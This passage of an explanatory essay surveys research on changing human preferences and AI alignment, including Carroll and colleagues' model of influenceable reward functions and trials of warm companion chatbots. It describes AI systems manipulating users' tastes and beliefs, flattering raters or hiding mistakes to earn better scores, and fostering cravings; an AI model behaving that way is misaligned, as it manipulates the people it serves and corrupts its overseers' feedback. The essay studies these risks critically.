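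Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Their answers varied more when a choice was difficult for them, when they took many features into account, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide.

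Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the instability is not just random noise. The pattern for difficulty does not support this conclusion, because they measured difficulty by how close a participant's scores for the two patients were, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, closer scores produce more switching by chance alone. Their main measure of stability also combines repetitions within a session with repetitions days apart, although comparing the two would help separate noise from change.

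A second measure gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, but careless answering alone should not have made agreement depend on the time between sessions.

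The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups, and found three patterns of change:

- The 196 people with stable answers increasingly relied on the features that mattered most to them. This was true both of the 147 whose models were stable and of the 49 whose models were not.
- Another 55 people gave varying answers but had stable models. They went on weighing many features in much the same way.
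- The remaining 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to different features shifted considerably between sessions.

The last group probably didn't keep revising its principles. Sixty answers are too few to estimate the importance of eight features reliably, so careless answers alone would make the estimates fluctuate. The measure of shift also adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only grow. This group did shift more than the others, but it also answered faster than the 55 people with varying answers and stable models, which suggests less thought.

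The first pattern is also ambiguous, but for a different reason. People may have simplified their decisions because they were tired, or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from the others, but both produce the same choices. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average, and tiredness should largely wear off in that time, so a steady trend across sessions looks more like a settled view, or boredom with the study.

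People with unstable preferences were harder to predict. A model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the number of questions since training increased. A language model trained on everyone's choices together had a smaller difference of 5 points, but it made more errors in every group than the model trained on individual choices.

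Laypeople choosing between imaginary patients may be less consistent than surgeons choosing between real ones, and a few days is a short time for moral views to change. Even so, the study shows that a system trained on one session can misrepresent some people within a week. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but the reasons people give for liking chili suggest that they cannot always explain their preferences accurately.

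Response times are another possible source of evidence. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that they show how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not. Someone who picks stew at once presumably wants it more than someone who hesitates. But quick answers can be careless, as they may have been in the kidney study, so response times need checking against the answers to repeated questions.

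### Keeping up with a change

A system can also continue learning after its initial training. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that it must receive feedback on its actions to do this reliably. Suppose an assistant chooses between two actions every day for 100 days. The right action changes once, on a random day, and nothing the assistant observes beforehand reveals which day. Without feedback, its best strategy is to switch halfway through, which still leaves it wrong on about 25 days on average. If the user corrects its first mistake, it can avoid making any more.

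The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action, but a real correction might be noise. The proof is also less reassuring for preferences that switch back and forth. If our diner changes her mind with every meal, an assistant that learns only from mistakes could be wrong several times a day, and it would do better to learn her mealtimes.

Feedback also arrives late. *PREFER* (2026) tests a system that summarises product reviews for a simulated user whose interest gradually shifts from one aspect of a product to another. Both versions of the system lagged behind the change, and one recovered poorly. The researchers suggest that a system can become locked into its early choice of what to show.

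Simulations depend on how their designers think preferences change. In *PEARL* (2026), the preferences of 75 percent of simulated users change rapidly over the first three rounds of training and then stay the same for seven more. *PEARL* leaves out continuous drift as unrealistic, on the grounds that preferences settle after a transition. That may be true of someone who moves to a new country, but hunger rises and falls repeatedly. The simulated preferences also move towards an exact reversal, so that a user's least favourite option becomes their favourite. Hunger is more likely to make nearly all food more appealing, while the person still prefers some dishes to others.

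*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers changing priorities from its recent circumstances. In one task, a simulated agent waits in a queue for food. It can keep waiting, which uses energy, or push in, which is unfair to others. No fixed balance between energy and fairness works well, because an agent that always waits may starve and one that always pushes in is unfair every time.

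The agent uses its last few observations to estimate how much weight each goal should have. It considers several possible sets of weights and acts on the one under which it expects the highest total value. It obtained the food in 40 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent for the best of the main alternatives. In a maze where deadlines, dangers and energy costs changed without warning, it succeeded in 59 percent of trials, while none of those alternatives succeeded in more than about 1 percent.

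These results come from simulated tasks, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and the agent infers its own priorities rather than a person's. The method would also need changing before it could infer what people want, because it favours goals that the agent can currently achieve. A man stuck in a long queue may still care about fairness even if he can't act on it, so it would be a mistake for a system to lower its estimate of that concern because he can't act on it.

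### Apples on weekdays, oranges at weekends

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests that many changing tastes can be described as consistent. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, he imagines preferring apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or wanting oranges only after a week of apples. A system that records one choice will misunderstand him, because his choices follow a single rule that depends on the day and on what he has eaten. Sensory-specific satiety would produce a pattern like the second example.

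For the reward model, this means giving stew one score when the woman is hungry and another when she is full. The gaps of 2.2 and −1.4 then no longer conflict. Her preference between stew and fruit varies, but the rule connecting it to hunger is stable, and the system can learn it.

Armstrong adds that people may be wrong about their own rules. Someone who wants an apple today may predict that he will want another tomorrow, when he will actually want an orange. If we asked him today, we would record the mistaken prediction. Armstrong therefore favours assessing preferences over time, although he notes that a person's present preferences could in theory cover such cases if they included a wish to be free to follow different tastes at different times.

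Deciding which circumstances to include is difficult because, with enough conditions, a system could fit a stable rule to any sequence of choices, such as wanting oranges on wet Thursdays after a phone call. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody makes enough choices to cover them all. Developers have to select a few conditions that are likely to matter and test whether the resulting rule predicts choices that weren't used to create it.

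The past choices a system learns from may also come from too few bodily states. A system that had watched the Dead Sea rats only before they ran short of sodium could not have predicted their reversal without knowing something about how bodies regulate salt.

### The body as evidence

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that AI researchers neglect this kind of knowledge. Researchers try to infer what people want from their words and actions, but bodies also regulate temperature, blood sugar and much else without anyone's awareness. Miller regards these processes as evidence of a person's values. He compares them to a thermostat, which feels nothing but has a goal in the sense that it keeps a house within a temperature range. Because people can't report what an organ such as the liver needs, he thinks AI systems would have to use medical sensors and a detailed understanding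 of biology to find out.

One of his examples is a girl with anorexia who says she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her body is close to a dangerous shortage of nutrients. A system that learned only from her words and choices would help her starve. In another example, someone wants more doughnuts although vegetables would be healthier.

Cabanac's temperature experiments support a modest version of this argument, since a system that measured core body temperature could predict a person's preference before they expressed it. Bodily measurements can also help distinguish a state-dependent preference from noise.

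Miller's stronger claim, that bodily processes are values in their own right, is less convincing. People have good reasons to avoid freezing because their bodies keep a temperature of 37°C, but those reasons seem to matter because of what freezing would do to the person. The line between brain and body is also hard to draw. Miller attributes the desire for doughnuts to the brain, but hunger and an inborn liking for sweetness contribute to it, and both are part of how the body gets energy.

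Miller accepts that a person's wishes may sometimes outweigh the body's needs. If a dying patient in severe pain has refused further treatment, he thinks we might want a medical AI system to respect that wish even while the patient's body is still working to survive. A system could therefore use a sensor to detect that someone is dehydrated or in danger, but the reading alone wouldn't be enough to decide whether to overrule what the person says.

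### Are values learned from simple rewards?

An AI system could predict changing preferences more easily if it knew how people acquire them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an explanation called *shard theory*, summarised in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They think the brain starts with fairly simple reward circuits and learns most values from the rewards these produce. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

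In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner gives one reason to think genes specify so little. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form in the same place in every brain. Genes therefore can't simply connect that concept to fear, just as an engineer would have trouble finding where a trained neural network represents trees. Turner infers that genes can't directly specify many human values.

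Miller objects that this makes the mind too much of a blank slate. In *The heritability of human values*, he cites an analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average *heritability* of 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. He reports that political values, religious values and food preferences are partly heritable, and that growing up in the same family usually makes little difference. He also thinks Turner misunderstands evolution. Genes that happen to build brains with useful fears will spread, he argues, without having to locate a concept in an adult brain.

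Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and that they could do this by altering the reward circuits from which people learn. This is a good answer to the heritability figures. A taste for chili can be partly heritable and still be learned, for instance if genes affect how easily people come to like the burn. Heritability also doesn't measure influences that everyone in a population shares. In a village where all the children grow up eating chili, upbringing could be the main reason people like it and still explain none of the differences in how much they like it.

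Miller's point about evolution is correct, but it doesn't explain how a brain comes to fear death. A commenter on his essay suggests that any inherited tendency would have to work indirectly, through learning. Byrnes's account of salt appetite shows how that could happen. If the rat learns which objects predict salt, the inborn circuit doesn't need to locate the rat's concept of a lever.

The result with the Dead Sea rats is also a problem for the simplest version of shard theory, in which past rewards create every attraction, because no past reward had drawn the rats to the salt lever. Shard theorists can explain the result by adding inborn circuits that respond to bodily needs, but this makes the innate part of the theory more complicated.

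*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) argues that shard theory emphasizes context, as conditioning does, but leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For example, labeling a smell "Parmesan cheese" instead of "vomit" immediately makes it much more pleasant, without repeated rewards. A system that tracked only someone's past rewards would miss that change, just as a system that tracked only past choices would miss the woman's hunger.

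## Which preferences should an AI system serve if it can change them?

An AI system that learns people's preferences and acts on them can also change them. Suppose a woman who dislikes chili lets an AI system plan her meals, and its developers train it to maximise how much she enjoys them. The system could plan the mild meals she already likes, or it could add a little more chili every week until she loves dishes she would once have refused. If she ends up enjoying her meals more, the system scores higher for changing her tastes than for satisfying the tastes she already had, although she never asked for the change.

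She might be delighted, but the same kind of training could teach a system to make someone crave an app he barely enjoys. Developers therefore have to decide whether to judge a change by the preferences people had before it, the ones they have afterwards, or in some other way.

### A model of changing tastes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step the system acts, the situation changes, and a reward function scores the result. The standard model has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, one for each state of mind the person could be in:

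score of a step = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action affects what happens next to both the situation and the person:

chance of what comes next = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example, a system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob would rate seeing them at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and rates seeing more of them at +100. No single plan is best by both sets of preferences, so someone has to choose which set to serve.

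Another example has the same numbers. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would accept what happens to Diana, but no formula that uses only these numbers can approve one case and reject the other.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. But they doubt that developers could list everything relevant for a system that influences people in many different ways. Developers would also have to decide which of those facts make a change acceptable, which is what the formula was supposed to determine.

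### Three meals

A smaller example shows how the outcome can depend on which preferences the system serves. The system plans three meals for the woman who dislikes chili, and it can either leave her tastes alone or change them with one very spicy meal.

| | Meal 1 | Meal 2 | Meal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her tastes alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Change them, scored by her tastes at each meal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
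| Change them, scored by her original tastes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Changing her tastes scores 16 against 15 for leaving them alone if each meal is judged by her tastes at the time, but only 2 against 15 if every meal is judged by her original tastes. Both calculations are correct for the same three meals.

The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two meals, the change would score 8 by her current tastes and leaving her alone would score 10. Over ten meals, the scores would be 72 and 50. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of tastes and a permanent change. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will score higher by making the change, however unpleasant the first step is.

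### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for. They find that each can either encourage influence people would object to or rule out changes people would welcome.

Two of the definitions use the person's current preferences. *Real-time reward* adds up the scores she gives at each step, much as a recommendation system counts clicks. It favours changing her tastes and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although it seems fair because she is the one eating the meal. *Myopic reward* considers only the next step, so the system would leave her tastes alone, because 5 is more than 0. But it would still choose harmful influence that raises the score immediately, such as a misleading headline that may get a click today and make the reader trust the site less tomorrow. It would also never introduce anyone to a food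 that tastes unpleasant at first.

*Initial reward* uses the preferences the person had at the start. It would protect the woman from unwanted chili but also stop her from learning to like it. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, it will keep showing them to him and steer him back to them if he begins to doubt. This definition can even lead a system to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there after he came to hate it, because he originally wanted to be a poet.

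*Final reward* uses the preferences the person has at the end. People often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight, but the system can improve its score by changing how they look back on it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to how chatbots are usually trained, with people rating answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake.

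Another approach is to consider how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. *Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences she would probably have had by then. This allows for growing up and changing her mind, but not for a taste she would have acquired only with the system's help. It also pushes the would-be poet into poetry, because without the system he would have kept his ambition. *Constrained real-time reward* uses her current preferences but forbids the system to alter how they develop. This rules out manipulation, but it also rules out most of what a good teacher or therapist does.

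*Privileged reward* uses one set of preferences that developers consider correct, such as those she would have if she were better informed. If they choose well, the system may do what she would want on reflection. But they need a good reason to think they know better than she does, and, as with the would-be poet, a system that serves one set of preferences can still lead someone away from those preferences.

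The last definition, *ParetoUD*, gives every possible version of the person a veto. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for one version of her without making another worse off. This rules out the change in the three-meal example, because the result is worse than doing nothing by the person's original tastes. Diana also stays on the couch under this rule.

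Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. They are right that a single veto makes the rule very cautious, but the rule can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so none of them vetoes the plan. Yet Charlie's own score at the time falls from −1 a day to −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

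These examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues chose the scores themselves and assumed that the system knows every set of preferences a person could have and how its actions would change them. Real systems know much less, but the assumption strengthens their case in one respect, because even with perfect knowledge, developers would not know which preferences to serve.

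### Do AI systems change what people want?

Evidence on real users has since become stronger. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship with its users. They found a pattern of numbers that made the chatbot warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings when added to its internal activity, and colder and more formal when subtracted.

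In their main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to a version of this chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of warmth, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. After every conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and once a week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

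After the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their earlier intentions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session each, and the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to their intentions a month later.

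Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting had separated from liking, as it can in addiction. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people's intentions changed. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month, and around half of the narrowing of the gap between warm and cold versions came from higher ratings of the cold ones. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that a pleasant study is ending without wanting to continue. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot.

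Sadness rose while liking fell in 23 percent of individual participants. Ordinary fluctuations in people's answers would put some of them in this group even if nothing had changed, so comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics.

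One behavioral measure was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44 percent did. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but enough people also said goodbye to the coldest version that warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

The warm versions lifted people's mood a little more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and people did not find them more helpful. Developers who went by engagement ratings would still choose a warm version, whether they collected the ratings on the first day or the last, but the results for helpfulness and health would give them no reason to.

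AI systems can also change beliefs that preferences depend on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with help from an opinionated language model. In another experiment, brief conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is Bob's case in reverse, and most people would probably welcome it.

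### Telling an acquired taste from an induced craving

A good standard should let the woman learn to love chili but protect a man who wants his companion app more each month even as he enjoys it less. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish such cases.

The simplest criterion is whether the person consented to the change. If she asks the system to help her enjoy spicy food, it is justified in serving her a dish she dislikes today. The man agreed to use an app, but not to crave it. However, people can consent to a change without knowing what it will be like, and they often acquire good tastes without consenting, as the Mexican children did when they learned to like chili at family meals.

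Consent can also conflict with later wishes. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Asking her again may show whether she has changed her mind or is only hungry, but it doesn't settle whether her earlier or present instruction should take priority.

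Another proposal is to allow only changes that people can reverse. A woman who tires of chili can go back to mild food, but a man who deletes an app may still crave it. Requiring reversibility is a sensible precaution because it limits the damage from a mistake. But it is a poor test of whether a preference is someone's own, because preferences formed through education can be a person's own and still be hard to reverse.

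The philosopher Jon Elster makes almost the opposite point in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that people form without noticing, to fit the options they have. Such a preference tends to reverse when the options change, so the fox would presumably want the grapes again if he could reach them. A preference that comes from learning tends to survive such a change.

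Elster's idea suggests checking whether a preference lasts when the person has more options. Suppose a lonely man says he prefers his AI companion to human company. If he loses interest in the app once he has friends nearby, his preference had probably adapted to loneliness, and a system that treated it as settled might help keep him lonely. The woman's love of chili should last even when she has plenty of other food. But a strong craving for the app might also last after the man has friends nearby, so the check would miss some of the worst cases.

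### Giving every self a share

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that when someone's values change over time, a decision should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight.

The three-meal example shows how much depends on the weights. Changing the woman's tastes is worth 2 by the old ones. Suppose that by her new tastes it is worth 16, and that three mild meals would be worth only 3. With equal weights, the options tie:

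- change her tastes: (2 + 16) / 2 = 9
- leave them alone: (15 + 3) / 2 = 9

Any extra weight on either set of tastes would break the tie. But if the system leaves her alone, the self who loves chili will never exist. If only selves who will exist count, leaving her alone is worth 15, and changing her tastes is better only if her old tastes get less than one-fourteenth of the weight.

Weighting makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it. It also treats her new taste and the man's craving the same way if their numbers are equal. Developers would first have to decide whether a strong pull towards an app counts as something he values or only something he wants.

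### The person's own standards

People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't, and someone who finds opera dull may wish she enjoyed it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express such *meta-preferences* directly.

Kanwal and Tran give them a central role. Their model separates immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values, and treats a person's beliefs separately from their preferences. It also separates what a system does from how its designers present it. They propose five limits on how a system may influence someone:

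- It should not create lasting conflict between what the person wants now and what they value in the long term.
- The person should be able to look back on the change without regret.
- The system should limit how far and how fast it changes preferences, compared with some baseline.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

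The woman's taste for chili would probably pass most of these tests. The man's craving would fail the first test if he would rather spend his evenings with friends. The fourth test rules out making Charlie more anxious about dehydration than the facts warrant, which the veto rule allowed. But it would not protect the man, because a craving need not involve any false belief.

Requiring that a person look back without regret is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences the person has at the end. If a system changed Bob's preferences thoroughly enough, he would regret nothing. The other limits would have to prevent such a change.

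The limit on influence has a different problem, which is that a mild, lasting change can count as more influence than a short, intense one. Kanwal and Tran measure total influence by adding up, over every step, the distance between a person's preferences and what they would have been under the baseline. A mild fondness for chili that shifts preferences by 1 unit for 50 steps therefore counts as 50, while an intense craving of 10 units that lasts three steps counts as 30.

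Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, meant to prevent rapid change, but their formula caps the distance at each moment from a baseline, which is how the person would develop without intervention. It therefore limits how far preferences move rather than how fast. Comparing each step with the one before would fix this. The baseline can also be wrong. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that it does not suit addiction, where a system may need to change someone's preferences considerably to help them.

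They leave the thresholds and measures open and do not claim that their list is the only reasonable one. They call these limits meta-preferences, but the designers would set most of them, and a person's own standards might differ. For example, someone who wants to be swept away by a new passion may not want a system to limit how fast she changes.

### How the change came about

Another approach is to consider how a preference was formed. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate attempts to shape one's own character, such as practising the piano until one enjoys it. In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nora Ammann connects legitimacy to self-determination, arguing that a change is more legitimate if people can notice it, question it and alter its course.

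This explains much of the difference between the chili and the app. The woman tastes every dish and can ask for less spice whenever she likes. The man may not know that the app's designers chose features to bring him back, and by the time he notices, he may struggle to stop. If the meal planner increased the chili secretly and denied doing so, its influence would be much less acceptable, even if she came to like chili just as much.

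The test should ask whether people could find out how a system is influencing them and stop that influence without much difficulty. This is more realistic than requiring people to reason their way into every preference, because much ordinary learning happens without deliberation. For example, chemotherapy patients can come to dislike a food even though they know it did not make them ill.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as such. This helps explain the difference between Bob and Diana. People hire a trainer to push them when they don't feel like exercising, but few sign up for a news service to have their political beliefs changed. Similarly, a tutor may try to make a pupil love poetry,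 but it is much less appropriate for a shop's recommendation system to do so.

Agreed roles work best where people already have experience of them. A companion app is partly a friend, partly entertainment and partly a product, and those roles have different standards. A friend can reasonably hope that you will miss them, but a company that profits from each visit has a conflict of interest when its chatbot says it will miss you.

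None of these tests is enough by itself. Consent can be uninformed, people can endorse a change because it altered their standards, and a system can satisfy every version of a person by frightening him. But a change that someone asked for, understands, can interrupt and still approves of after the influence has stopped is much easier to defend than one that fails all four tests. Her love of chili could pass them, but his craving would probably fail most of them, even if he said every evening that he wanted more.

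### When a system preserves old values

Developers might try to avoid these judgements by building a system that serves only people's existing values. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a system can also influence people, by holding them to values they would otherwise have outgrown. They call this *value lock-in*.

In their model, everyone has a personal AI assistant, and conditions in society change over time. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would work best under current conditions. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, the model says:

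change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person towards its estimate of her with strength α, and she learns from her surroundings at rate w. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, her values and the assistant's estimate eventually move at the same speed, but her values lag behind by:

gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

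Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without the assistant's influence, she lags by 0.1. With an α of 0.1 and a λ of 0.05, the gap triples to 0.3. If the assistant updates its picture of her ten times as fast, the gap falls to 0.12, so it holds her back much less.

In the model, people also rely more on an assistant that agrees with them. So a woman and her assistant can keep agreeing closely while both fall further behind, and she has no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

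The lock-in follows largely from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. An assistant that raised objections or introduced its user to unfamiliar ideas might push them away from those values instead. The model also counts falling behind changing social norms as a loss, although someone who resists a change may be right to do so, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could test the central assumption by randomly giving some people an assistant that remembers their opinions and others one that doesn't, then comparing how much their opinions change over a year.
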